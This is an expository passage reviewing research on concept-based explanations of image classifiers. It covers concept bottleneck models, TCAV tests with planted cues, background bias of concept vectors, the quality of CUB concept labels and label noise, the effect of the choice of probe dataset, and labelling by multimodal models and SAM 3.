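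With clearly legible digits, the CBM answered 80% of the boards without help, and the ordinary network answered 3%. The researchers suggest that the CBM benefits from learning the constraints and the rule separately. That is probably true, but the comparison overstates the benefit of concepts. A separate network read the digits for both models, but the CBM's layers already grouped them by row, column and block, while the ordinary network had to learn these groups from 600 training boards.

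At a lower resolution, the accuracy of the concept detectors fell from 97.5% to 92.3%. This raised the share of boards with at least one wrong concept from 25% to 59%, and the CBM answered only 59% of the boards without help. If the errors were independent, even the better detectors would get at least one concept wrong on about half of the boards ($1 - 0.975^{27}$). The actual share is lower because errors cluster on the same boards, since a single misread digit can affect a row, a column and a block at once. The researchers expect the same pattern in document checking, where many conditions must also all hold. Such errors would matter less for birds, where several markings indicate the same species.

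Having a person check more concepts did not always save more work. With legible digits, the CBM still declined to answer 42% of the boards it had originally declined, even after a person had verified every concept. The cause was the final layer, which gave invalid boards with only two violated constraints an 89% probability of being valid.

### Corrections that make the model worse

Another test with the robots used a label-free CBM, with concept labels from CLIP instead of the generator. Correcting every concept of the selected robots with its true label lowered the accuracy from 71.9% to 53.6%. To find out why, the researchers replaced the model's concept predictions with the same predictions rounded to yes or no. This left every yes-or-no answer unchanged but still lowered accuracy on the robots concerned by 11 points on average, compared with 15 for the true labels. Most of the loss therefore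 came from replacing the exact values, and the researchers attribute it to leakage.

They repeated the test on two collections of real images. On photographs of 25 CUB species, correcting every concept raised the accuracy of a CBM with human labels from 39.6% to 70.6% and lowered that of a label-free CBM from 84.8% to 44.5%, although these figures come from a single run. On images of skin lesions, the accuracy of the model with clinicians' labels rose from 69.0% to 83.8%. The label-free model's accuracy fell from 69.7% to 60.0% after up to two corrections per image, then recovered to 68.8% after all corrections.

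The harm found on rendered robots also appeared on photographs, but the explanation may not fully apply to them. A robot either has knees or doesn't, so any finer variation in the value for "knees" must reflect something other than the concept. A bird's belly, however, can be faintly or heavily spotted, and a graded value may reflect this difference. The correction replaces the value with a fixed high or low one, so on photographs it may remove real information about the concept along with the leakage.

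## Experiments on photographs with a planted cue

Nobody knows all the features a classifier relies on in photographs, but experimenters can plant a known cue. They add the cue, such as a caption or a hospital tag, to the photographs of a class and train a classifier on the altered data. They then measure how much the classifier relies on the cue by comparing its answers on photographs with and without it. Finally, they check whether an explanation method assigns the cue a similar importance.

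### Captions in photographs

Kim and colleagues used this design to test TCAV, which scores a concept by how often a small step along its CAV raises the class score. They wrote a caption into each photograph of a zebra, cab or cucumber. They then trained four networks, each with a different share of the captions, from none to all, replaced by random words such as "rabbit".

The researchers tested each network on photographs without captions to find out what it had learned. A network should still do well on these if it recognises cucumbers by their appearance, but badly if it relies on the word. For TCAV, they computed one CAV from the photographs of a class and another from the captions, with all the other pixels randomly shuffled.

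All four networks recognised cabs mainly by their appearance, and the TCAV score for the picture was high in each. For cucumbers, accuracy on images without captions was higher in networks trained with more random captions, and so was the TCAV score for the picture. In both cases, the TCAV scores matched the approximate ground truth.

Accuracy on photographs without captions shows whether the network can recognise the object from the picture alone, but not whether it ignores a caption when there is one. A network that could recognise a cab from either the picture or the word would still be accurate without captions, even though the word affected its scores when present. Putting the caption "cucumber" on a photograph of a cab would reveal this effect.

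Kim and colleagues also asked 50 online workers to judge the networks trained with no random captions and with only random captions from their saliency maps. The maps were of two kinds, integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages the maps of many slightly noisy copies of an image. For each class and kind of map, a worker saw four photographs with their maps and rated how important the picture and the caption were to the network on a 10-point scale. The workers identified the more important of the two only 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They were very confident about as often when they were wrong as when they were right. Whenever one kind of map led workers to the right answer, the other did not.

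This is strong evidence against using these maps to compare two concepts, but weaker evidence that TCAV is better, because the study did not ask anyone to judge the networks from TCAV scores. TCAV also had the advantage of a CAV made for captions, which a user would only think of making if they suspected that captions mattered.

### Objects pasted into scenes

A caption looks like nothing else in a photograph. Yang and Kim (2019), in *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, used more natural additions. They cut out objects of ten kinds, such as dogs and backpacks, and pasted them at random positions into ten kinds of scene, such as bedrooms and bamboo forests. Each object was between a third and half the size of the scene. With 1,000 images for every pair of object and scene, they had 100,000 images in which the object gave no clue to the scene. They then trained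 one classifier to name the object and another to name the scene, using the same images. The accuracies confirm that the two classifiers rely on different things:

| Test images | Object classifier | Scene classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Objects pasted into scenes | 91.1% | 94.0% |
| Objects on a grey background | 93.1% | 9.8% |
| Scenes without pasted objects | 9.7% | 95.5% |

Nobody knows exactly how important the dog's pixels are to either classifier, but they must matter much more to the object classifier. Yang and Kim therefore measured an explanation method by the difference

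$$\mathrm{MCS} = G(f_{\text{object}}) - G(f_{\text{scene}})$$

which they call the model contrast score. $G$ is the importance that the method gives the pasted object. For a saliency map, it is the average brightness of the map over the object's pixels, and for TCAV it is the TCAV score. Comparing two classifiers prevents a method from doing well by giving every object a low importance.

TCAV had the largest difference, followed closely by Grad-CAM, a saliency method that uses the gradients at the last convolutional layer. This ranking is only a rough comparison, because a TCAV score and the brightness of a saliency map are different quantities.

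A second experiment avoids the problem of scale. Yang and Kim trained ten scene classifiers. For the first, they pasted a dog into every image of one scene class, for the second, into every image of two classes, and so on up to all ten. The dog identifies the scene when only one class contains it and is useless when all ten do. They then removed the dog from images of bamboo forests, the class that had a dog in every version, and compared the loss of accuracy with each method's scores. TCAV's scores correlated most strongly with this loss, again followed by Grad-CAM's. The scores of Guided Backpropagation, which passes only positive signals backwards through the network, hardly changed, and its maps showed the dog's outline whether or not the dog mattered to the classifier.

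Across the ten classifiers, removing the dog lowered accuracy by 14 to 21 percentage points when it had appeared in one to six classes, but by at most two points when it had appeared in seven or more. The correlation therefore mainly measures whether a method can distinguish these two groups of classifiers, not whether it can rank all ten by the dog's importance.

Yang and Kim ran two further tests, which compare saliency maps of the same scene with and without a dog. In one, they adjusted the dog's pixels until adding it barely changed the classifier's scores. In over 80% of the images, most saliency methods still gave the area much more importance with the dog than without it. Only Grad-CAM and the plain gradient largely avoided this mistake. Neither test works for TCAV, which has no score for a single image, so the evidence for it comes only from the comparisons between classifiers.

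### Cues that the user does not know about

In the experiments so far, the researchers planted a cue and then used the explanation method to test for it. Someone who receives a finished classifier does not know which cue to test for. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of an engineer who has to check a network that assesses knee arthritis from x-rays. Unknown to her, the network relies on a hospital's tag in the corner of the images. The question is whether an explanation would reveal this.

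They planted three cues: a hospital tag, a pattern of vertical stripes and a blurred background. The images were x-rays of hands, from which the network had to estimate the patient's stage of growth, x-rays of knees, and photographs of dogs. Each cue appeared in the training images of only one class. To confirm that a network relied on the cue, they took images that it did not assign to this class $j$, added the cue and counted how often the answer changed to $j$. They call this share the spurious score:

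$$\mathrm{SC} = P\big[f(x_{\text{with cue}}) = j \;\big|\; f(x_{\text{without cue}}) \neq j\big]$$

They counted a network as faulty if its score exceeded 0.85 and as normal if the score was below 0.1 for every cue and class. This score directly measures the effect of the cue, unlike accuracy on photographs without captions.

For the hand x-rays, a radiologist labelled images for clinical concepts such as the wrist and the finger joints. When the researchers added a CAV for the planted cue, TCAV showed that the faulty networks relied on the tag or the stripes, but it did not detect their reliance on the blur, even though the researchers knew what to look for. The clinical concepts' scores did not differ significantly between faulty and normal networks for any of the three cues, so an engineer who tested only those concepts would have had no reason to suspect a fault.

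One possible reason is that TCAV ignores the size of an effect, so a faulty network could rely much less on the wrist and still get the same score. The version that averages the effects might reveal more, but the engineer would still need a normal network for comparison.

When the cue was present but the network ignored it, TCAV scores rarely gave a false alarm, while saliency maps often did. Adebayo and colleagues compared each map with an ideal one that highlights only the cue, using a similarity measure on which 1 means identical. On the dog photographs with a tag, the gradient maps scored 0.71 for the faulty network and 0.76 for the normal one, so they highlighted the tag at least as clearly when the network ignored it.

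A method that discovers concepts without labels, such as ACE, could in principle find a cue that nobody suspected. Adebayo and colleagues expect this to work for a tag, which ACE can cut out of the image, but not for a blur, which has no outline. Some real cues are more like the blur. For example, Adebayo and colleagues mention a network for detecting hip fractures that relied on the type of scanner, which can affect the whole image.

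### What people made of the explanations

Adebayo and colleagues also recruited 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model before. The participants rated whether they would recommend using a dog-breed classifier, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). Only some were warned about possible false cues. The study tested TCAV, SmoothGrad and a method that shows the training images with the most influence on a prediction. A control group saw only the predictions. The table gives the median ratings.

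| Explanation | Normal, no warning | Faulty, no warning | Normal, warning | Faulty, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

Only the group that used TCAV after a warning clearly rejected the faulty classifier. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that TCAV can help when the cue is visible and people know about it beforehand.

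The ratings support this less clearly than the TCAV scores do. With TCAV, participants rated the faulty classifier one point lower than the normal one, with or without the warning. The warning lowered both ratings by a point, so it may have made these participants more cautious in general instead of helping them use the explanation to identify the fault. Medians on a five-point scale are too coarse to show which happened.

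Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, object that explanations may contain information about an unknown cue even if people cannot see it. They replaced the human judge with a classifier. For each cue, they trained 100 networks that relied on it and 100 that did not. They then trained the classifier to tell the two groups apart using the explanations of 70 networks from each, and tested it on the explanations of the remaining 30 in each group. An accuracy of 50% would mean that the explanations contained no usable information.

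When the explanations were concepts extracted from the network, the judge was right 71.5% of the time for a small square, 70.7% for a stripe and 74.4% for noise over the whole image. With saliency maps, the figures were 79.9%, 83.1% and 71.7%. For the stripe, the judge was still right about 60% of the time when the concepts came from images without it. This suggests that learning the cue also changes how a network represents ordinary images, a change that the significance test of Adebayo and colleagues may have been too weak to detect.

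However, the cue was unknown only to the person reading the explanation. The judge had learned from 70 networks with this cue, and the engineer with the arthritis network has no such collection. To make one, she would already have to know which cue to test for. These experiments also used simple rendered shapes, in which a small change in an explanation may be easier to detect than in x-rays or photographs. The explanations do contain information about the cue, but Cardozo and colleagues do not offer a way to find a cue that nobody has thought of.

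### Replacing the background

Planted cues have an advantage over rendered shapes because the network has to find them in a real scene. But most of them are easy to see, have a clear outline and occur with only one class. The correlations in ordinary photographs are usually weaker and harder to separate from the object. Experimenters can add a tag to any x-ray, whereas a flicker's spots and the red mark on its head appear together on the same bird. TCAV's failure with the blur suggests that good results with captions and tags may not carry over to such cases. Yang and Kim similarly regard their pasted objects as an easier test than natural photographs. They expect a method that fails this test to fail harder ones too, but a method that passes may still fail them.

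Experimenters can get closer to ordinary correlations by breaking one that already exists. Photographs of foxes usually show vegetation, so a CAV for "fox" may partly depend on vegetation. Schwalbe, Mikriukov and colleagues (2025), in *On Background Bias of Post-Hoc Concept Embeddings in Computer Vision DNNs*, tested for this by cutting out the object and replacing everything around it. They used three kinds of background:

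- *Pasted scenes*: a photograph from Places205, a large collection of indoor and outdoor scenes.
- *Patchwork*: an image divided into irregular cells around eight random points, each filled with a piece of a scene.
- *Generated scenes*: pictures of settings such as deserts, jungles and outer space, made from text prompts by an image generator called Würstchen.

The concepts were 20 kinds of object from the Pascal VOC collection and 50 from ImageNetS50, both of which include outlines of the objects. The seven networks were five image classifiers and two object detectors, which also locate the objects they recognise.

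They tested Net2Vec, which applies the idea of a CAV to single positions. It trains a linear classifier to decide from the activations at each position whether the concept is there. This gives a map of the concept, which they compared with the true outline using intersection over union. They also tested a variant that computes a separate vector for each training image and averages them.

They began with vectors trained on ordinary photographs and tested them on objects pasted into ten groups of scenes. The table shows how much the overlap with the true outline changed for some of the Pascal VOC objects, relative to that on arbitrary backgrounds. The figures are Net2Vec averages over the seven networks.

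| Concept | Field | Indoors | Road | Engine room |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cow | +8.8% | −19.1% | +0.2% | −17.9% |
| Horse | +8.0% | −12.5% | −0.1% | −15.1% |
| Cat | −1.9% | +8.4% | +2.1% | −0.3% |
| Car | +10.9% | −17.8% | −6.8% | −27.5% |
| Train | +14.8% | −22.8% | −4.9% | −32.5% |

All of these images were made by pasting, so the cut edges alone cannot explain the differences. Engine rooms were difficult for almost every concept, probably because of their busy textures, so those losses are weak evidence of any particular association. The opposite results for cats and cows indoors are better evidence of a bias, because the same rooms helped with one concept and hindered the other.

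Schwalbe and colleagues emphasise the danger of a detector that misses animals on roads, but their own figures give little support to this example. On roads, performance barely changed for cows and horses, and fell by 0.9% or 2.4% for the red fox, depending on the method. It fell more for vehicles and street signs. Some of that loss may come from unlabelled cars and signs in the road scenes, since detecting them would count as an error. The researchers tried to filter out such scenes and acknowledge that the filter is imperfect, but they do not think wrong labels explain the whole loss.

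They were also surprised that animals were easier to find in fields, where they should blend in. They suspect that the vectors use the field as additional evidence for the animal. Another possible explanation is that the vectors learn to separate an object from its surroundings in the same photograph, so they learn the difference between fox and grass from photographs of foxes in fields, but not the difference between fox and tarmac.

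### Whether the bias comes from the photographs or the network

A vector can be biased by the photographs that define the concept or by the network's activations. Schwalbe and colleagues separate these two causes by training new vectors on objects with random backgrounds. To see why this works, suppose a network's two activations at each position are (3, 0) for a fox, (0, 3) for grass and (0, 0) for a road.

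If all the training photographs show foxes on grass, the difference between the means is (3, −3), which represents "fox and not grass". The dot product with this vector is 9 for a fox and −9 for grass, so we put the cut-off halfway, at 0. A road also gives 0, so a little noise is enough for the detector to mark pieces of road as fox.

If half of the backgrounds are grass and half are road, their mean is (0, 1.5) and the difference becomes (3, −1.5). A fox now scores 9, grass −4.5 and a road 0. The cut-off halfway between the fox's score and the average background score is 3.4, so the detector correctly rejects the road. Using random backgrounds removed the bias, which came from the concept photographs.

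In a different network, the activations for a fox on a road might be (0, 0), the same as for the road alone. Then no direction or cut-off can detect this fox, whatever concept photographs we train on. The drop on roads remains because the network has not kept the information that the detector needs, so an engineer would have to change the network.

Vectors trained on random backgrounds did better on images with new backgrounds and lost little or nothing on the original photographs. The gains were especially consistent for some concepts, including cows, dogs and dining tables, which suggests that the concept photographs for these had caused part of the problem. One altered copy of each training photograph was enough, and using up to 32 copies brought no further improvement. The patchwork backgrounds had no clear advantage over pasting the object into another scene.

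A drop that remains after this training may come from a scene that is difficult for any detector, such as an engine room, or from the detector itself, which is linear and can miss information that the activations encode nonlinearly. It cannot come from a link between the object and its usual background in the concept photographs, because the random backgrounds have broken that link. The drop also does not prove that the network's own predictions are less accurate. Schwalbe and colleagues leave open whether the biases they found can be used to construct images on which the networks fail. For a classifier, one could test this by pasting foxes onto roads and fields and comparing how often it still classifies the images as "fox".

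## Where concept labels on photographs come from and how reliable they are

Experimenters know which images contain a shape or cue they added themselves. For ordinary photographs, concept labels come from people who answered questions about the pictures, or from models trained on such answers. A concept detector's accuracy on photographs is therefore its agreement with those labels, which in most studies of CBMs come from the CUB dataset.

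### How a species gets its concepts

CUB contains 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species. Each photograph is labeled for 312 yes-or-no attributes, which makes almost 3.7 million labels. According to Koh and colleagues, each label came from a single online worker who was not a bird expert. Workers also rated their certainty, on a scale that *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (2026) gives as 1 ("not observable") to 4 ("definitely"). CUB also records the positions of 15 body parts and whether each is visible.

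Such answers can go wrong for three different reasons:

- *The label is wrong.* The belly is plainly white, but the worker ticks "grey" by mistake.
- *The concept is ambiguous.* Two careful workers look at the same belly, and one calls it red while the other calls it rufous, a reddish brown. This example comes from Koh and colleagues.
- *The concept is not visible.* The bird has its back to the camera, so the photograph doesn't show the belly at all.

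Koh and colleagues dealt with the noise by taking a majority vote within each species to produce class-level labels. They then dropped attributes that fewer than ten species had after the vote, because a network would have too few examples to learn from. This left 112 attributes, which most later studies of CBMs have used. The filter discards any marking that only a few species share, although such a marking may be the best evidence for those species.

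Majority voting handles random errors better than ambiguity. With about 59 photographs per species, the majority would almost always be right even if a fifth of the answers were wrong at random. But if 45% of the workers call a belly red and 45% call it rufous, neither colour gets a majority, and the species is labelled as having neither a red nor a rufous belly.

The vote also creates new errors when birds of the same species look different or face different ways. Suppose a species has 60 photographs, and only the males have a red mark on the head:

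| Photographs | Worker's answer | Label after the vote |
|---|---|---|
| 32 males with the mark in view | Present | Present |
| 4 males with the mark in view, overlooked by the worker | Absent | Present |
| 14 females without the mark | Absent | Present |
| 10 males with the mark hidden | Absent | Present |

The mark has 32 votes out of 60, so it counts as present in all the photographs. The vote corrects the four careless answers, but it also gives the mark to 14 birds that don't have it and to ten photographs that don't show it. If two more workers had overlooked the mark, all 60 photographs would be labeled "absent". *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models* (2023) defends the vote because it improves a model's overall performance, but warns that it can make the model less fair. In the example, the females are labeled as having a mark they don't have.

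When concept labels describe the species rather than the individual picture, a detector can score well by recognising the class and outputting its typical concepts. The same shortcut works on ConceptShapes at a high $s$, and it may explain some of a CBM's 97% accuracy on the CUB concepts.

Instance-level labels avoid the problem, but they bring back the careless and ambiguous answers. The certainty ratings could help sort these answers if researchers agreed on what the ratings mean. *Addressing Concept Mislabeling in Concept Bottleneck Models Through Preference Optimization* (Penaloza, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) treats a rating of 1 as the lowest degree of confidence. If a 1 instead means "not observable", the worker has given no answer about the belly, and leaving the label out would be better than treating it as doubtful.

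Random cropping during CBM training can also hide concepts. Penaloza and colleagues covered the white underparts of a bird in one photograph, and an ordinary CBM's answer to whether the bird had white underparts changed from a certain yes (1.00) to an almost certain no (0.01). The correct answer was that the color couldn't be determined from the covered photograph, but yes-or-no labels give the network no examples of that answer.

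### Flipping labels on purpose

Nobody knows how many of the labels on CUB are wrong, so researchers have studied the effect of label errors by adding more errors. In *An Analysis of Concept Bottleneck Models*, Park, Mun and colleagues (2025) flipped each concept label with a fixed probability before training. Their main models used independent training. The last column of the table gives accuracy after they replaced every predicted concept with its true label.

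| Labels flipped | Concepts right | Species right | Species right after all corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.5% | 74.3% | 99.8% |
| 10% | 93.8% | 57.7% | 98.4% |
| 20% | 91.6% | 50.3% | 95.7% |
| 30% | 89.1% | 23.3% | 89.4% |
| 40% | 85.4% | 4.0% | 53.1% |

Species accuracy falls much more sharply than concept accuracy, partly because even a small percentage of errors adds up over 112 concepts. The average number of wrong concepts per photograph rises from about four to about 16.

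The errors also fall on the concepts that matter most. For each species, Park and colleagues identified the concepts that lost more accuracy than average, about 23% of the total. With 40% of the labels flipped, the model got these concepts right only 39.6% of the time, compared with 98.6% for the rest. In 189 of the 200 species, the five concepts with the largest weights in the final layer were all in this less accurate group.

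Park and colleagues suspect that the vulnerable concepts are semantically more ambiguous. But an accuracy of 39.6% on a yes-or-no question is worse than guessing, which ambiguity alone would not explain. The rarity of most concepts, which they also mention, suggests a simpler explanation. Suppose 10% of the photographs show a certain concept. If 10% of the labels are flipped, 9% of all photographs are wrongly labeled "present" and 9% correctly, so half of the "present" labels are wrong. If 40% are flipped, 36% of photographs are wrongly labeled "present" and only 6% correctly. A network trained on such labels would do well to answer "absent" whenever it is unsure. It would then be right about nearly all the markings a species lacks but would often miss those it has, which are usually the ones that identify it.

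Corrections cannot undo all of the damage because the final layer also learned from the flipped labels. For Le Conte's sparrow, "grey back" had one of the largest weights when the labels were clean, but at 40% noise its weight almost vanished and irrelevant concepts gained large weights. Correcting "grey back" then changes a value that the model hardly uses. Even with every concept corrected, this model was less accurate than the uncorrected model trained on clean labels.

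At moderate noise, corrections still help, and they help most when people correct the concepts the model is least certain about. With 20% of the labels flipped, correcting five random concepts raised species accuracy from 50.3% to 56.2%. Correcting the five least certain concepts raised it to 71.2%, and correcting the ten least certain raised it to 82.0%. At 40% noise, correcting the ten least certain concepts raised accuracy only from 4.0% to 10.7%. Sharpness-aware minimisation, a training method that looks for network settings where small changes barely raise the loss, added about four points at 20% noise and one point at 40%.

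By contrast, with 40% of the labels flipped, the jointly trained model still named the right species for 50.1% of the photographs but got only 57.3% of the concepts right. Leakage probably explains how it could identify species despite getting so many concepts wrong. Someone who checked only species accuracy would prefer this model, although its explanations were little better than random guesses.

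The joint model's concept accuracy should be read with some caution, however. At 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% noise, it was 85.9%, 78.4%, 67.6% and 57.3%, always slightly below the share of labels that had not been flipped. This could happen if the model learned the wrong labels as readily as the right ones, or if it predicted the concepts well but was scored against flipped labels. In the second case, its true concept accuracy would be higher than these figures.

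Wrong concept labels reduce accuracy less when the classes are easier to tell apart. On AwA2, a collection of photographs of 50 kinds of animal with 85 attributes, flipping 30% of the concept labels lowered the independent model's class accuracy by 9.4 points, compared with 51 points on the birds. At 40%, however, its accuracy dropped from 86.5% to 41.9%. Wrong class labels did little harm in comparison. When Park and colleagues corrupted both kinds of label, the result was almost the same as with wrong concept labels alone.

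### Noise that resembles human error

Randomly flipping labels imitates careless annotation, but ambiguity and hidden parts affect particular concepts in particular photographs. Park and colleagues came closer to imitating ambiguity by corrupting labels within groups of related attributes, such as the wing colours. The effect on species accuracy was similar to that of random flips, and concept accuracy fell slightly more at high noise levels.

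Penaloza and colleagues flipped more labels where the workers had been less certain, from 10% of those with a certainty rating of 4 and 20% of those with a rating of 3 up to 40% of those with a rating of 1. For a jointly trained CBM, species accuracy fell only from 75.3% to 73.3%, while the average concept AUC fell from 0.937 to 0.876. As with random flips, the joint model's concept predictions suffered more than its species predictions. A concept embedding model lost more on both measures, with accuracy falling from 80.0% to 70.4% and AUC from 0.946 to 0.831.

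They also propose a remedy, concept preference optimisation (CPO). The usual loss adjusts the network for every label, whereas CPO samples a yes or no for each concept from the network's own prediction and adjusts the network only if the sample differs from the label. CPO therefore assumes only that the label is better than the network's guess. With the certainty-based noise, a CBM trained with CPO reached 79.3% accuracy and an AUC of 0.913.

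Not all of CPO's improvement comes from resistance to noise, because it was already 4.7 points more accurate without added noise. Its lead grew to 6.0 points when noise was added. Penaloza and colleagues also report that corrections remained more effective after CPO training than after ordinary training, except at the highest noise levels.

Penaloza and colleagues' theoretical explanation is less convincing. If $p$ is the probability that the network assigns to the label, the usual loss pushes the network towards the label with a strength of $1-p$, and CPO with an expected strength of $(1-p)^2$. They prove that wrong labels therefore distort the updates less under CPO. But the updates from correct labels also shrink, and halving the usual loss would reduce the distortion too. CPO reduces the push only from 0.9 to 0.81 when a wrong label contradicts a confident network ($p = 0.1$), but from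 0.1 to 0.01 when the label agrees with the network ($p = 0.9$). CPO thus gives relatively more weight to labels with a low $p$, many of which are wrong when the labels are noisy.

All these experiments start from the majority-vote labels and treat them as clean, so they measure the effect of making the labels worse but not how much the existing errors already reduce the models' performance.

### One classifier, two sets of labels

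Most methods that explain a finished classifier borrow their probe dataset, with its concept labels, from another collection. Ramaswamy and colleagues tested whether the choice of collection matters. They explained one network, which sorts photographs into 365 kinds of scene, with two probe datasets, ADE20K (19,733 photographs) and Pascal (10,103 photographs). Both are part of Broden, the collection used in *Network Dissection*, and have labels for objects and their parts.

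Their simplest explanation was a weighted sum of concept labels that predicts the classifier's output, with a penalty that keeps the number of concepts small. The table shows the concepts with the largest weights for four of the scenes.

| Scene | Explained with ADE20K | Explained with Pascal |
|---|---|---|
| Hockey arena | Grandstand, goal, ice rink, scoreboard | Plaything, road |
| Cornfield | Field, plant, sky, streetlight | Tire, sky, dog, water, signboard |
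| Legislative chamber | Seat, chair, pedestal, flag, witness stand | Microphone, book, paper |
| Bedroom | Bed, cup, tapestry, lamp, blind | Bed, frame, wood, sofa, bedclothes |

The classifier is the same in both columns, so the differences come from the photographs and their labels. Dogs, for example, appear in 12.0% of the Pascal photographs but 0.5% of the ADE20K photographs. A weighted sum like this gives weight to concepts that correlate with the classifier's output in the probe dataset, and the presence of a dog can correlate with that output without affecting it.

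*Network Dissection*, which names single units, was equally sensitive to the choice of collection. Ramaswamy and colleagues named 123 units with each collection, and 60 got very different names. One unit was named a pool table detector using ADE20K and a horse detector using Pascal. The CAVs from the two collections were also nearly unrelated. Even the vectors for "ceiling", among the more similar, had a cosine similarity of only 0.27. Vectors from two halves of the same collection would also differ somewhat, and comparing them would show how much of the mismatch is due to the change of collection.

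Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend using a probe dataset that resembles the classifier's training data. They admit that this is difficult, because few large datasets have concept labels.

### Concepts that are harder to learn than the class

An explanation such as "bedroom, because of the bed" suggests that the network first recognises the bed and then infers the room. Ramaswamy and colleagues argue that this cannot be right if beds are harder to recognise than bedrooms. To test whether concepts are harder to recognise than the classes they explain, they trained a linear classifier for each concept on the features of a pretrained network and compared the results with the accuracy of the scene and bird classifiers.

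They measured average precision, which is high if the pictures with the highest scores show the concept. Since a common concept would have an advantage over a rare class, they adjusted the figures as if every concept were as rare as a class, one picture in 365 for the scenes and one in 200 for the birds. The median adjusted figure was 7.6% for the Broden concepts and 37.5% for the scenes. For CUB, it was 2.3% for the concepts and 65.9% for the species.

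They then took ten random scenes and looked at the five concepts that an explanation method called IBD ranked as most important for each. Every scene had at least one concept that was harder to learn than the scene itself. For bathrooms, which scored 43.3%, all five were harder: toilet (39.9%), shower (18.8%), countertop (12.6%), bathtub (11.1%) and screen door (9.6%).

The median of 2.3% for the bird concepts does not contradict the 97% accuracy of CBMs on CUB, because the two figures measure different things. Suppose one bird in 200 has a certain marking, and a detector finds 90% of the birds with it but gives a false alarm for 5% of the others. The detector is right about 95% of the time, but only about 8% of the birds it picks out have the marking, because the false alarms far outnumber the hits.

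The comparison also puts the concepts at a disadvantage. The concept detectors were linear classifiers on fixed features, while the scene classifier had learned its features for the task, although giving the detectors features from a scene network made no significant difference. Errors in the concept labels also lower the concepts' scores. And a network can recognise a class more easily than any one of its concepts if it combines many weak signals, as a birdwatcher can identify a bird from several half-visible markings. A low score therefore casts doubt on an explanation without refuting it.

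### How many concepts people can handle

Ramaswamy and colleagues also asked how many concepts people can handle in an explanation. They recruited 125 online participants, most with little knowledge of machine learning. Three groups saw explanations with 8, 16 or 32 concepts. For each of ten photographs, they ticked the concepts they could see, and the interface used these to calculate scores for four possible scenes. They then guessed which of the four the classifier had chosen. A fourth group saw no concepts, only ten example images for each scene.

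| Explanation | Concepts found | Median time per photograph | Right guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 71.7% | 17.4 s | 64.8% |
| 16 concepts | 61.0% | 27.5 s | 63.2% |
| 32 concepts | 56.8% | 46.2 s | 63.6% |
| Example images | – | 11.6 s | 60.0% |

Participants missed more concepts as the list grew, but their guesses did not get worse. The small advantage over example images may be due to chance, since each group had only about 31 people and the standard deviations were between 22 and 30 points. When asked which explanation they would prefer, given that longer ones are correct more often, 82% chose 8, 16 or 32 concepts and only 6% chose 64.

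Ramaswamy and colleagues conclude that explanations should use no more than 32 concepts. They based this limit on what people preferred and how many concepts they overlooked, not on how well they predicted the classifier's output. The 112 concepts of a CUB model far exceed this limit, while the label-free CBM of Oikarinen and colleagues, with 25 to 35 nonzero weights per class, is close to it.

With only eight concepts to check, untrained people still missed more than a quarter of those that the collection listed for the photograph. They either overlooked these concepts or disagreed with the annotators, and both would introduce errors if these people labelled a collection themselves.

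### Labels from language models

Automatic labelling is attractive because it can cover any concept that can be named. The crudest version doesn't use the photographs. Park and colleagues asked ChatGPT which of the CUB attributes each species has, and report that its answers agreed with the human labels only 21.8% of the time. Coin flips would agree with half of all yes-or-no labels, so this figure presumably measures the overlap between the attributes that ChatGPT and the human labellers marked as present.

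A CBM trained on these labels named the right species for 68.5% of the photographs, compared with 74.3% for one trained on the human labels. This drop of 5.8 points is surprisingly small, since randomly flipping only 10% of the human labels lowered accuracy by 16.6 points. The reason is probably that ChatGPT gave every photograph of a species the same list. Even a list full of mistakes can identify a species if it is always the same and differs from the other species' lists, but random flips make the labels inconsistent. A CBM can therefore learn to recognise flickers reliably by their "blue wings", even though flickers don't have blue wings and the explanation is false every time.

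Multimodal models, which accept pictures as well as text, can label photographs individually. In *Low-cost concept-based localized explanations*, Fernández-Gutiérrez, Bello and colleagues (2026) tested four of these models without special training. Each model received a photograph with a red box around an object or part and had to pick one name for it from a list. The photographs came from PASCAL-Part, a set of roughly 10,000 in which people had outlined about 25,000 objects of 20 kinds and 157,000 parts of 89 kinds. The table gives the share of answers that exactly matched the human labels.

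| Model | Parameters | Objects | Parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA 1.6 | 7 billion | 62.2% | 15.5% |
| Gemma 3 | 12 billion | 79.2% | 37.7% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 24 billion | 81.0% | 41.5% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 32 billion | 88.6% | 51.1% |

The results for parts are more relevant to concept-based explanations, which often refer to beaks, wings and legs. The small size of parts accounts for some of the difficulty. In a preliminary test, enlarging them raised Qwen2.5-VL's accuracy from 44.2% to 51.0%. A second collection, with 19 kinds of human body part and clothing, gave similar figures, between 14.4% and 48.1%. The larger models in the table consistently did better on parts, and all four models are modest in size, so these figures are not an upper limit for current systems.

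Longer lists of names are harder for the models. ADE20K has about 3,000 labels, too many to put into a prompt, so the models answered in their own words and a text encoder matched each answer to the most similar label. The best model then named 26.6% of the objects and 43.7% of the parts correctly. Some of the errors may be reasonable descriptions that the encoder matched to the wrong label. The test also gave the models the correct box every time, so it did not measure whether they could find the regions themselves.

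### Outlines from a phrase

*SAM 3* (Carion, Gustafson and colleagues, 2025), the third version of Meta's Segment Anything, takes a short phrase, such as "yellow school bus", and outlines everything in an image that fits it. It separately predicts whether the thing is in the image at all, because recognising this can require the whole scene, while drawing an outline depends on one place in it.

Training the model to judge whether a phrase applies to an image required many phrases that nearly apply but don't. In one experiment, adding 30 such phrases per image raised the correlation between the model's yes-or-no answers and the true ones from 0.44 to 0.68. Without this training, a labelling model would often mark a concept as present just because the image contains something similar.

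To produce the training data, one model proposed phrases, another drew outlines, and annotators checked whether each outline was good and whether any object had been left out. Carion and colleagues then trained other models to do these checks so that people could concentrate on difficult cases. This roughly doubled the speed of annotation. The result was 52 million outlines for 4 million different phrases, plus a set of 1.4 billion outlines that no person had checked.

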